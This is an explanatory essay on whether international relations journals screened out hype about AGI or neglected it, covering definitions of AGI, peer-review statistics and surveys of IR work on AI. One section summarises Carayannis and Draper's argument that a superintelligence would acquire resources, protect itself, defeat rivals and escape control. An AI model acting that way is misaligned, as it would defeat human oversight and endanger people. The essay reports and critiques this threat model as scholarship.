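# Did International Relations Journals Filter Out Hype About AGI or Miss a Real Change?

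## What does AGI mean, and how do international relations journals decide what to publish?

International relations (IR) is the academic study of relations between states and other actors in world politics, and security studies is its branch concerned with war, force and threats. Scholars in the field publish mainly in books and in refereed journals, whose editors ask other specialists to review articles before publishing them. For years those journals carried hardly any claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Some people credit the editors with good judgement, and others accuse them of neglect. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how loosely people use the term AGI and how journals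 choose their articles.

### Rival definitions of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces an early definition to Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and international security*. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's work, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Researchers still have no agreed measure of AGI.

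Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, require it to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their test gives equal weight to ten areas, including reasoning, memory, mathematics, vision and speed, and its tasks follow the test batteries that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores show how the test works more than they describe AI in late 2026.

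OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The claim that AGI will arrive by 2030 and upset the balance of power between states needs different evidence under different definitions. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, anyone can check the date by giving a system the tests. But meeting that definition does not establish the political consequences, because they leave out physical skills and say explicitly that their score does not directly predict automation. Under OpenAI's definition, the date is harder to check because it takes evidence from workplaces across the economy. The political consequences follow almost directly, though, since a state whose machines outperform people at most paid work would very probably gain wealth and power. A reviewer who asks for evidence of political consequences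 is therefore asking for much more under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition than under OpenAI's.

Forecast dates also depend on how the question is worded. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites an older expert survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same event. The paper also tests the claim that current systems already are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. Of five families of definition, the claim held only under the one based on task performance. It did not hold under three others, and the result under the economic family was undecided for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and nobody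 has yet repeated it independently. The narrower point, that the same system can meet one definition of AGI and fail another, does not depend on the exact scores.

Companies add to the confusion. OpenAI has also described AGI, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which leaves out economic work. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered a third test, $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. OpenAI's new statement of principles dealt less with a future AGI and more with present problems, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026)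 argues that human cognition is itself not general, and that a definition is inadequate if nobody can measure whether a system meets it.

The term "superintelligence" causes less trouble, perhaps because nobody claims to have a test for it. Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describe it as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They also list kinds of AI that could matter to states and arrive before or after AGI, such as systems that can run multi-stage cyber campaigns against power grids or engineer a pandemic pathogen. Scholars can therefore study much of what worries governments without using the term AGI.

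### Three different claims

People who say they do or don't believe in AGI may be talking about whether it is possible, whether it will arrive by a certain date, or whether it would change world politics in a specific way.

A working system would prove that AGI is possible. Until one exists, people who think it is possible can point to the human brain, which shows that general intelligence can exist in a physical object, and to machines that can do a growing share of what the brain does. Failure to build AGI by any given date would not prove it impossible, because it might still be built later.

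Trends in test scores, surveys of experts and the forecaster's past record all help readers judge a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Once the predicted date comes, readers can check whether the forecast was right, provided that the forecaster defined AGI in advance.

There can be no direct evidence of AGI's political consequences before AGI exists. Researchers have to reason from theory, the history of earlier technologies, mathematical models, war games, and AI's existing effects on how states behave. They often argue that Y would follow if AI could do X, without claiming that AI will be able to do X. A reviewer can judge whether Y follows from X without believing that AI will gain that ability.

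Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, uses IR theory to argue about the consequences of AGI. The field has long distinguished "high politics" (security and survival) from "low politics" (trade and technical cooperation). Max likewise separates AGI that states would build for defence and intelligence from commercial AGI, and expects governance to split the same way, with practical cooperation on technical standards but secrecy and distrust over military systems. Max supports this partly with a study of relations between the European Union and Russia, in which trade and energy cooperation outlived a strategic crisis. The argument does not depend on when AGI will arrive, but Max opens by stating as fact that AGI's readiness is accelerating, and a reviewer who doubts that could easily hold it against the rest of the paper.

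### One manuscript, from submission to print

Suppose a scholar submits a paper to the IR journal *Security Studies* arguing that the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. A former associate editor of the journal describes the route a submission takes in *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, an essay about what AI-written manuscripts may do to academic publishing.

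The editor-in-chief reads the manuscript first and may reject it without consulting outside reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise, one of seven associate editors sends it to reviewers. IR journals usually use two or three, and at many journals neither the author nor the reviewers know the other's identity. After reading the reports, the associate editor usually rejects the paper but sometimes invites the author to revise it. Successful papers go through one or sometimes two rounds of revision before acceptance. The former editor found the reviews sometimes contradictory and occasionally baffling, so the associate editor has to rely a good deal on their own judgment of the field.

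International Organization, a journal that covers all of international affairs, invites articles that propose generalizable theories, improve social scientific knowledge or offer new empirical insights. These criteria raise some awkward questions for the imaginary manuscript.

- Reviewers expect a link to existing theory. Balance-of-power theory predicts that other states will combine against one that pulls ahead, so the author must explain why they would fail to do so this time.
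- They expect cases or data. No state has ever had AGI, so the author has to use earlier technological leads and defend the likeness.
- They expect a design that could prove the author wrong. If it turned out that rivals had closed most such leads within a few years, would the author give up the thesis? A paper that has no answer is in trouble.

Few manuscripts get as far as these questions. Political scientists know less than one might expect about how many do, because journals in the discipline long kept their submission data private, as Yoder and Bramlett (2011) found when they surveyed the journals for *What Happens at the Journal Office Stays at the Journal Office*. Some figures are available, including rough rates for International Organization on that journal's *Review process* page. *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers*, a simulation study of editors and reviewers, gives older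 rates for *International Studies Quarterly*, the flagship journal of the International Studies Association. The *Activity Report* of the journal *International Relations* covers its 2025 submissions.

| Journal | Period | Desk-rejected | Accepted or published | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *International Organization* | undated | about 40% | about 5% | International Organization |
| *International Studies Quarterly* | 2014 | 46.2% | 8.9% | *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers* |
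| *Security Studies* | about 2025 | 75% | not given | *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us* |
| *International Relations* | 2025 | 80.6% (304 of 377) | 4 articles so far, 51 undecided | International Relations |

*International Organization* publishes about one in twelve of the papers that reach its reviewers, based on the figures in the first row. Neither of the two highest desk-rejection rates, at *Security Studies* and *International Relations*, is evidence of hostility to any particular subject. Submissions to *Security Studies* had doubled or tripled, and many of the new manuscripts were off-topic papers on computer science or internet security that people seemed to have produced with AI. Submissions to *International Relations* rose from 173 articles in 2023 to 377 in 2025.

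Journals also differ in who rejects papers. In 2014 the *American Journal of Political Science*, a general political science journal, accepted 9.6% of submissions, close to the rate at *International Studies Quarterly*, but desk-rejected only 20.7%. At *International Studies Quarterly*, editors judged the substance of papers themselves before sending any to reviewers. An editor there could have rejected a paper alone, either for finding AGI far-fetched or for finding the paper poorly argued, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

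The editors of a policy magazine such as *Foreign Affairs* choose the essays themselves and often commission them. They look for a timely argument by someone worth hearing and can print it within weeks. A think tank publishes work by its own staff, sometimes after review by colleagues or invited outsiders, and the institution and its funders have a say in which subjects it covers. An essay or report on AGI can therefore reach ministers long before a journal article on the same subject gets through its first revision. However, no anonymous specialist with the power to stop publication has tried to refute its argument.

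### What the discipline rewards

Reviewers' preferences have changed over time, and a large study now covers political science, the field to which most IR journals belong. In *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 91,632 articles that 156 journals published between 2003 and 2023. In the samples they checked, human coders agreed with the model on whether an article was quantitative 98% of the time and on its research design 73% of the time.

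Torreblanca and colleagues focused on quantitative articles that try to explain something, and on what supports their causal claims. Design-based studies rely on how the supposed cause was assigned, whether by the researcher or by outside events, as in a randomized experiment, a draft lottery, or a legal cut-off that separates similar people. Model-based studies rely on statistical assumptions, such as that a relationship is linear and that the researcher has controlled for everything relevant. Over the two decades, design-based studies rose from 15% to 40% of these articles, while model-based studies fell from 57% to 39%. The rise came mostly in the leading journals. Design-based papers also received more citations, though Torreblanca and colleagues do not claim that the design caused the citations or that political science has become more accurate. They describe a change in how scholars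 justify causal claims in print.

Design-based methods are poorly suited to arguments about AGI because it does not yet exist. Researchers cannot compare states that have it with states that lack it, and no lottery or cut-off has assigned it. The older, model-based approach would not help, since it needs data too. Forecasting is rare in the journals, where Torreblanca and colleagues found 240 predictive studies among 37,163 quantitative ones. Survey experiments, which made up 44% of design-based papers in 2023, could easily cover AGI. A researcher can show randomly chosen people a story about a rival's superintelligence and ask whether they would support a strike. But this measures opinions about AGI, not what AGI would do.

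Higher standards of causal evidence probably made AGI papers harder to place in the most prestigious journals, but they cannot explain an absence across the whole field. Only 27% of IR articles in 2023 were quantitative, against 84% in the study of American politics, so most of the field still works with historical cases, formal theory or normative argument. A careful paper on what would follow if AGI were built could have been published using any of these methods. Critics had already objected that the new standards push aside large, historically contingent processes such as democratization and state formation, which are also hard to study by experiment.

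### Two views, and how to test them

One view is that editors and reviewers rightly kept out poorly supported speculation. The other is that they left the discipline unprepared as AI capabilities advanced.

Both could be true, since reviewers might have judged every manuscript correctly while the field ignored a question it should have studied. Each view therefore needs its own test.

Hype is a claim stated with more confidence or wider scope than its evidence supports. Saying that the journals published little about AGI because they filtered out hype means that authors submitted AGI claims that went beyond the evidence available at the time, and that editors and reviewers rejected them. An overconfident paper does not become sound because its prediction later comes true. The filtering explanation fails if the journals received few such papers, or if they also made false rejections by turning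 away sound conditional work.

A discipline has a blind spot when it does not study an important question and so cannot advise on it. To show that a blind spot exists, a critic needs evidence that the question mattered to governments, that IR scholars had enough reason to study it beforehand, and that they had little to offer when it became pressing. The criticism is wrong if research on related subjects, such as military AI or arms races, already gave governments what they needed, whether or not the papers had AGI in their titles.

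## What have international relations journals published about advanced AI?

IR journals published a good deal about AI between 2014 and 2024, most of it about war, and hardly anything about AGI. The best evidence is three surveys of the field, one from 2019 and two from 2024. There is much less evidence for 2025 and 2026.

### Three surveys of the field

In *Algorithms at War* (2019), Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo asked how rapid advances in AI might affect military power. The article appeared online in June 2019 and in print in 2020 in *International Studies Review*, which specializes in surveys of research. They found "little empirical or theoretical study" of the question by scholars of IR and security studies, even though AI was becoming important in plans to modernize armed forces. The gap they described was wider than a neglect of AGI, because the field had hardly begun to study the AI that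 already existed.

*Charting AI IR*, by Baele and Bukhari, traces the first attempts to study AI in international relations to the early 1990s. In 2016, Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne argued in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that AI would have "a profound impact on the conduct of strategy" and disrupt the balance of power. But the large increase in publications came only in the 2020s.

*Charting AI IR* introduces a forum (a set of short linked essays) that *International Studies Review* published in 2024. Its subtitle is "Much Ado About Nothing?" Baele and Bukhari begin with a survey in which 73% of 480 AI researchers thought automation by AI would probably change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. More than a third thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. Baele and Bukhari suggest that AI may come to matter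 to the discipline about as much as nuclear technology did in the 1940s and 1950s.

They then sort the IR research on AI into work on war, on international law and norms, and on strategy. Most of it is about war, where they expect military AI mainly to help the states that are already strongest. They worry more about nuclear weapons, because AI in command systems could detect an attack faster but also escalate a crisis through a chain of automatic decisions. On law, they call the diplomatic effort to restrict autonomous weapons "almost fruitless". On strategy, they report a disagreement about whether the first state to master AI would gain a lasting lead. They conclude that AI seems to deepen existing rivalries rather than overturn the international system. They have no category for the catastrophe that a third of the AI researchers thought plausible, probably because there was so little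 IR research on it.

The forum mentions AGI by name once, in the closing essay by Eugenio Garcia, a Brazilian diplomat. He says in one sentence that countries may need to coordinate in the long run "in case" someone builds AGI that does not share human preferences, then turns to the fragmented state of AI governance.

The third survey, Bode's *AI Technologies and International Relations*, appeared later in 2024 in the *RUSI Journal*, the journal of a British defence think tank. Bode found that IR research on AI went back further than she had expected and centred on four themes.

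- **Balance of power.** Scholars ask what happens if one state leads in AI, and whether rivalry between the United States and China will turn into an arms race. Others, mostly specialists in military innovation, doubt that AI gives armies as large an advantage as people claim.
- **Governance.** Lawyers and IR scholars ask how to regulate AI across borders. Governments broadly agree that existing international law is inadequate, but have mostly produced declarations and voluntary principles.
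- **Disinformation.** This research deals largely with Russian campaigns and with faked video and audio. Some of it finds the effects of such campaigns nearly impossible to measure.
- **Ethics.** Scholars ask which decisions people may hand over to machines, particularly decisions to kill.

AGI is not among the themes, and no title in Bode's reference list contains the words "general intelligence" or "superintelligence". She does discuss hype, and takes her working definition of AI from *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, an interview with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. She wants to put the excitement in context by tracing the technology back to older kinds of automation.

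Bode's findings on the first theme help explain why AGI was so easy to leave out. She reports that strategic studies mostly applies its existing concepts to AI, drawing mainly on structural realism, the theory that states behave as they do because of how power is distributed among them. A scholar who treats AI as one more source of state power, like steel or oil, has little reason to ask whether a very capable AI would be something different. Bode also describes newer research that questions the old concepts, for example by treating technology companies as actors in their own right. But that work deals with the companies' influence over regulation and their control of data and infrastructure.

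*Algorithmic Warfare* reviews social science research on automated and autonomous weapons, including work on strategic stability, ethics and the laws of war. In the special section of the *RUSI Journal* that included Bode's survey, five experts discuss whether AI requires new theories of IR. In the same section, Payne, Watts and colleagues (2024) ask in *Analytical Frameworks and the Geopolitics of AI* whether AI is really so transformative or whether "the hype [is] destined to deflate".

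### What the articles argued

The journals first covered autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer wrote in *Survival* in 2017 about how these weapons would affect strategic stability, and Michael Horowitz wrote about the same problem in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019. In 2018 Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss asked in the *Review of International Studies* how autonomous weapons were changing international norms. The journals also published sceptics, including Antonio Calcara and colleagues, who explained in 2022 why drones had not revolutionized war in *International Security*, one of the field's most prestigious journals.

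All of these authors could start from weapons that existed or that armies were developing, but Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen argue that the field still exaggerated. In their contribution to the forum, they complain that IR scholars tend to assume that AI will transform war and to reason from the technology's general features without empirical evidence, much as early writers on cyber conflict did. In their view, this produces simple stories in which AI makes everything "bigger, faster, smarter, better". They would rather have scholars study the institutions that adopt AI, since those institutions determine what the technology does in practice. If they are right, journals published plenty of hype about military AI, although they cite examples and do not measure how common the fault is.

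The journals also published forecasts. Stephane Baele's own essay in the forum is about deepfakes, the realistic fake text, images, audio and video that AI can produce. He lists four uses for them in information warfare:

1. to divide a rival society;
2. to rally a state's own public before a conflict;
3. to mislead a rival about military strength, for example with fake satellite pictures of missile launchers;
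4. to blackmail or discredit individual politicians and diplomats.

He cites an experiment in which a short fake video of a politician making an offensive joke lowered viewers' opinion of that politician. He also describes a simulation in which a non-state group's fakes brought the players to the brink of a war between the United States and China. But he concedes that predictions about AI in information warfare "still rest on hypothetical scenarios", and then says that these scenarios will undoubtedly come true.

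Sticher's 2024 essay *War and peace in the age of AI*, in the *British Journal of Politics and International Relations*, makes nearly the opposite forecast. She thinks the argument over whether AI is a revolution or hype distracts from a subtler change already under way. Despite the worry about disinformation, she expects leaders to end up with better information about their adversaries' intentions and actions. Many IR theories explain conflict partly by each side's uncertainty about the other, so less uncertainty would change how states deal with each other in general. Sticher presents the piece as a reflective essay with a research agenda. Both she and Baele reason about effects that nobody could yet observe, and journals published both, so a rule against speculation cannot explain the shortage of articles on AGI. Journals accepted speculation about AI when it started from systems that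 readers could already use.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London came closest to discussing AGI, though he did not use the term. He had previously argued that AI would suit tactical decisions, such as manoeuvre and the aiming of weapons, but would do badly at strategy, which depends on understanding what other people intend. In his forum essay he repeated this argument and said he would have stopped there had he been writing a year earlier, but large language models, which generate text by learning the patterns of human writing, had made him doubt it. He had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, about naval warfare. Its first answer favoured submarines, but when he asked again it would not choose between submarines and surface ships. He considered it an unreliable adviser with no concept of what it was discussing. Even so, he thought language models could link several specialized systems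 together, which he called "a possible route to more general-purpose AI".

A few exchanges with a chatbot are weak evidence, and Payne does not claim otherwise. The essay is unusual because a specialist used a journal in his own field to revise his view of AI's limits in response to improvements in the technology.

In *AI and the future of IR*, Toni Erskine asks whether a machine can bear moral duties. The article appeared in 2024 in an issue of the *Review of International Studies* about the next fifty years of world politics. IR scholars usually treat individual people and formal organizations, such as states, as agents that can be blamed for what they do. Erskine works out what a machine would need to count as one, and concludes that machines currently lack "reflexive autonomy", which she regards as a requirement for moral agency. If soldiers or governments treat a machine as responsible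 for a killing anyway, they weaken the idea that people and institutions must answer for what happens in war.

This reasoning would apply to AGI as much as to a present-day targeting system, because Erskine's test concerns what a moral agent must have, and a very capable machine might still fail it. Her use of "currently" leaves open whether future machines could pass, but her practical lesson is for wars fought with today's machines.

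The one example from a Chinese IR journal makes a similar argument. *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations* (2025), which Peking University's School of International Studies lists among its journal articles, describes AI as "human-like but not human". It argues that AI can imitate intellectual work and expressions of kindness but cannot experience benevolence (*ren*) or wisdom (*zhi*), and that IR should put people back at the centre of theories that had reduced them to rational calculators. The abstract does not mention AGI, and a single article is a poor guide to what Chinese journals publish.

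### AGI in passing

The field's publications usually mentioned AGI only in passing. An early exception is Horowitz's 2018 article on AI and the balance of power in the *Texas National Security Review*. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, cite him for the idea that the first state to develop AGI could lock in its economic or military supremacy by stopping rivals from developing their own. This version of the claim about decisive strategic advantage was therefore available to IR scholars from 2018. Baele and Bukhari, however, cite Horowitz's 2018 and 2019 work for nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI spreads so quickly through civilian industry that being first will matter less than it did with nuclear weapons. Both conclusions can hold if ordinary AI spreads and AGI does not, but nobody in these surveys examines whether that is likely.

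The same journal published *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article on the institutions behind military automation. It mentions worries about "so-called artificial general intelligence" when it introduces the public debate.

Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala's 2023 book *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* describes AGI as a hypothetical system that could apply what it learned on one problem to an entirely different one. They argue that because the systems now in use are narrow, there is no need to fear a near future in which superintelligent machines replace states. Arsenault (2023), in *Review*, approved of this as a caution against exaggerated thinking that could mislead governments. The inference is weaker than she allowed, because a prediction about the near future also needs some estimate of how fast today's systems are improving. Elsewhere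 Arsenault criticized the book for not asking whether machines could eventually become actors in world politics, so she did not object to thinking ahead.

By March 2026 a journal article could mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) without qualifying the term. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on international cooperation over AI, lists "an unrestrained push for artificial general intelligence" among the things that could go wrong if countries compete to weaken their safety rules. It cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. The article mentions AGI only in that clause and does not explain the term.

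These examples are too few to show a trend. A proper count would cover *International Security*, *Security Studies*, *International Organization* and *International Studies Quarterly* year by year and separate articles about AGI from those that only use the term, so that Garcia's one sentence doesn't count as much as a whole paper. No such count has turned up, and the surveys can't replace one because the latest came out in 2024. The four journals' 2025 and 2026 issues remain unchecked, and even two or three substantial articles on AGI in them would change the record for those years.

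### Nathan Sears and existential threats

Nathan Sears, a young scholar who used IR theory to study threats to humanity's survival, came nearest to bringing superintelligence into the IR journals. *Existential security* (Sears 2020), published in *Global Policy*, defined these as human-made threats that could cause the collapse of civilization or, at worst, human extinction. Security scholars usually focus on the safety of the state, but Sears argued that they should focus on the safety of humankind. Under his approach, states and global institutions would still protect people, but through mutual restraint and resilience, and with future generations in mind.

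He set out the theory behind this in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, published in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*. States have traditionally protected their people with armies, alliances and the threat of war, which made sense while a state could survive by being stronger than its rivals. He argued that once people can destroy civilization, these methods endanger every state that uses them, including the strongest. Every state's survival then depends on the others' restraint, and international relations can no longer take national security as its starting point.

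AI does not appear in the abstract of either article, but Sears had it in mind. In *Scientific Progress vs. Power Politics*, an editorial for a Canadian science policy organization, Sears (2019) wrote that advances in hardware, software and data "might make 'superintelligence' a reality". *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to him in Global Policy, lists AGI with nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and climate change among the dangers that concerned him. Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), who introduced a set of articles about his work, mention "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals do not match human ones.

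Because the theory covers a larger class of dangers, it does not depend on AGI being possible, let alone close. Nuclear weapons are enough to support it, so a reviewer sceptical of superintelligence could drop that example and still accept the theory. The drawback is that the theory explains little about AGI in particular. For instance, it concerns mutual restraint between states, which built nuclear weapons, and does not explain how to restrain the companies building advanced AI.

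Sears died in a fire in Montreal on 16 March 2023, aged 35. According to the obituary *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he was in the city for the International Studies Association's annual conference, where he had spoken the day before about why states fail to treat threats to humanity as security problems. His panel was called "Catastrophic-Existential Risks and World Orders", so the discipline's main conference was already covering such risks.

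Other scholars took up Sears's concept without concentrating on AI. In *Existential security*, Hobson (2023) praised Sears for bringing IR to the study of existential risk, but criticized that wider field for treating threats as objective facts and paying little attention to sociology or critical work on security. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, published in the *Journal of International Political Theory*, Lewis-Jones (2025) applied the concept to nuclear weapons and proposed restoring relations between the great powers through a common security arrangement.

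### A peace treaty to restrain superintelligence

Carayannis and Draper published a full argument about superintelligence and war, based partly on IR theory, in *AI & Society*, a journal about the social effects of AI. They distinguish the danger that a state might use a superintelligence to conquer the world from the danger that the superintelligence might go to war for its own purposes.

Carayannis and Draper draw on Nick Bostrom to argue for the second danger. They argue that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that great intelligence does not guarantee humane values. A machine with almost any large goal has reason to acquire resources, protect itself and defeat rivals, because these help it reach the goal. Even a benevolent machine might seek control of the world to protect people from other machines. They conclude that if anyone develops a superintelligence,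 its independence is "almost inevitable no matter the internal control mechanism".

The rest of the argument builds on the security dilemma, an idea familiar to IR scholars. When one state builds a powerful weapon to make itself safer, it makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. Carayannis and Draper draw on Shiping Tang, who argues that states can ease the dilemma by signalling peaceful intent and watching how others respond. Carayannis and Draper argue that a treaty would be such a signal. It would formalize the present general peace between states, end the practice of declaring war and seek to stop existing wars, including civil wars. It would also try to prevent a pre-emptive attack on a superintelligence that meant no harm. They want a separate convention on cyberweapons and AI alongside the treaty. They hope the treaty could also influence the superintelligence, if it valued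 peace.

The argument for a treaty has two serious weaknesses. First, the United Nations Charter has required states to refrain from using force since 1945, yet Carayannis and Draper acknowledge that costly wars between states continue. Their treaty would have to succeed where the Charter has failed, even though the prospective weapon is more tempting. Second, if a superintelligence would almost inevitably escape control, an agreement between states addresses only the danger of war between them, and protection from the machine itself depends on its goodwill. They also concede that a 2017 survey found little evidence of military projects to build AGI, which weakens their case for urgency.

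Draper (2020) posted the argument online in April 2020 in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, a preprint (a paper posted before any journal has accepted it), and invited comments on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. *AI & Society* received the co-authored version on 24 October 2021, accepted it less than eight weeks later and printed it under the heading "Open Forum". In the preprint's abstract, Draper wrote that a superintelligence emerging in a world where war is still normal "may constitute" a catastrophic existential risk. The claim is more confident in the published abstract, which replaces "may constitute" with "constitutes".

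## Were papers on AGI rejected, or were they rarely submitted?

The public evidence does not establish that scholars submitted papers about AGI and IR journals rejected them, though people on both sides of the dispute usually assume this. A search found no author who describes an IR journal rejecting a paper on AGI, no editor who reports declining one, no journal report that counts submissions on the subject, and no call for papers that invites them. A longer search through blogs, conference panels and newsletters might still find such evidence. For now, the idea that reviewers filtered out AGI papers is an inference from what the journals published.

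The lack of complaints is weak evidence that journals rejected no AGI papers. Scholars seldom talk publicly about their rejections, especially when they are looking for a permanent job and may want to submit to the same journal again. If journals had rejected several hundred AGI papers, there would probably be some public trace, but a dozen rejections could easily have left none.

Editors who have written publicly about AI have mostly discussed manuscripts produced with it. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, by a former *Security Studies* editor, discusses the AI-written papers that reached the journal and does not mention any paper about AGI. E-International Relations' *Reflections on Generative AI in Academic Writing* is about the same problem. Its author runs a website that publishes IR scholarship and had become sick of reading AI text.

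The former *Security Studies* editor came closer to the question in a later essay, *We’re all going to die?*, which reports seeing "almost nobody in my field asking what a species-level threat does" to global politics, with Nathan Sears as the exception. The essay adds that many colleagues are understandably sceptical of AI executives' warnings. Someone who handled manuscripts for three years at a leading security journal might have noticed if many AGI papers were being rejected. But an associate editor might never have seen the papers that the editor-in-chief rejected without peer review.

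### The arithmetic of rejection

Even a complete list of rejected AGI papers would be hard to interpret, because leading journals reject nearly all submissions. *International Organization* accepts about 5%, and *International Studies Quarterly* accepted 8.9% in 2014.

If the journal treats a paper on AGI like any other, the paper has a 94% chance of rejection. The chance that the journal rejects 20 such papers in a row is 29% (0.94^20), so an unbiased journal would quite often reject all 20. Researchers commonly doubt that a result is due to chance when its probability falls below 5%, which here takes 49 rejections in a row. It would take 33 at *International Studies Quarterly*'s rejection rate and 59 at *International Organization*'s.

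A milder bias would be harder to detect. If reviewers' dislike of the subject halved an AGI paper's chances, the journal would accept about three of 100 AGI submissions instead of six. But an unbiased journal would accept three or fewer by chance about 14% of the time.

The example also assumes that AGI papers are as good as other submissions. If they are worse, the journal should reject more of them. So 49 rejections in a row would be good evidence that AGI papers were accepted less often than the average submission, but would not show whether the papers were weak or the reviewers were prejudiced.

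Readers know much less than this because they never see the rejections. Suppose one journal receives 40 AGI papers and prints two, while another receives four and prints two. The two journals look the same to a reader who counts articles, but the first accepted 5% of its AGI papers, about its normal rate, and the second accepted half. An unbiased journal with a 6% acceptance rate would print two or more out of four only about 2% of the time. Either the second journal received unusually good papers or its editors were keen to publish them.

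The difference matters to anyone who thinks two articles are too few. To publish more, the journal with 40 submissions would need to give the subject more space or receive better papers. The editors of the journal with four could have done little more, because too few authors submitted papers.

### Other reasons for the silence

Four explanations could account for the lack of AGI papers in International Relations journals even if the journals rejected none. Each would leave different evidence than if a journal had received many AGI papers and rejected them.

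| Explanation | Trace in the journals' records | Trace elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers rejected AGI papers | Many submissions, with a lower acceptance rate than comparable papers | The same papers in other journals, or online and never published |
| Authors expected rejection | Few submissions on AGI, though the same authors submit other work | Conference papers and dissertation chapters on AGI that never went to an IR journal |
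| Authors preferred faster outlets | Few submissions | Essays, reports and preprints by IR scholars, with no later journal version |
| AI researchers had no career reason to write for IR journals | Hardly any relevant submissions from computer science departments | Papers on AGI and world politics at computer science conferences |
| Few IR scholars had training in AI | Few submissions, and editors who struggle to find reviewers | Few dissertations, courses or panels on AGI |

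If authors held back because they expected rejection, journals could have kept AGI out without rejecting any papers, and submission records would not show their influence. A scholar who needs articles in leading journals to get a job has good reason to pick a safer topic. Sears left AI out of the abstracts of his journal articles, which would fit this explanation, but he may simply have found nuclear weapons the better example. There is no public evidence of his reasons.

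In a 2022 interview with E-International Relations, Philip Schrodt, a political scientist who left academia to become a data scientist, estimates that an idea takes about five years to reach print in a top journal. He adds that repeated revision tends to make work "ever more boringly conventional". In computer science, he says, researchers publicize, test and refine a very promising new method within three to six months. He calls his answer a rant and gives no data. If he is roughly right, a scholar who took up AGI when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would reach print in late 2027, so a thin record in 2026 is unsurprising. The delay explains the earlier silence less well, because the argument that AGI could lock in one state's supremacy dated from 2018, which left time for a response by 2023.

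AI researchers may rarely submit to IR journals because they win jobs and reputations through their own field's conferences and journals, so they have little to gain from years of revision at an IR journal. This explanation is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured the effect. A simple count of rejected manuscripts could be misleading, because *Security Studies* has received off-topic computer science papers, and rejections of those could look like hostility to the subject of AI.

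The best-supported explanation is that few IR scholars know about AI. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo found in 2019 that the field had hardly studied existing AI, even though journals were willing to publish work on it. A field with so few people working on military AI probably didn't produce many papers on AGI. The "almost nobody" remark in *We're all going to die?* is consistent with this, though it is one person's impression.

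IR journals can neglect an important subject even when the evidence for it is strong, as they have with climate change. According to E-International Relations' *IR's Great Derangement* (2024), climate change appeared in only 6% of articles in the top 25 IR journals from 2017 to 2021, often as a test case for existing theories. The article also cites a narrower count, in which 0.77% of articles in five top IR journals between 2015 and 2019 were about climate change. Editors who wanted to keep out speculation had no reason to keep out a subject with so much science behind it. The thin coverage of AGI is therefore poor evidence that journals were filtering out hype. Like the AGI record, though, the climate figures cover only published articles, so they don't show whether scholars wrote too little or reviewers rejected too much.

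### How reviewers treat unusual work

Researchers have studied rejected work in other fields, and their results give some idea of what would happen to an unusual manuscript in IR.

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. Of these, 808 were eventually published, and Siler and colleagues used later citations as a rough measure of quality. By this measure, the journals generally chose well. Papers that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than papers rejected after review, and papers with lower reviewer scores received fewer citations than those with higher scores. Yet the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

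Missing all 14 is a less serious failure than it sounds, because the three journals published only 62 of the 808 manuscripts. A random draw of 62 would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The result is good evidence that the editors could not reliably spot the papers that would become most influential. It is much weaker evidence of prejudice against unusual ideas, because a paper can be highly cited without being unconventional, and an editor may reject a good paper because it is outside the journal's subject.

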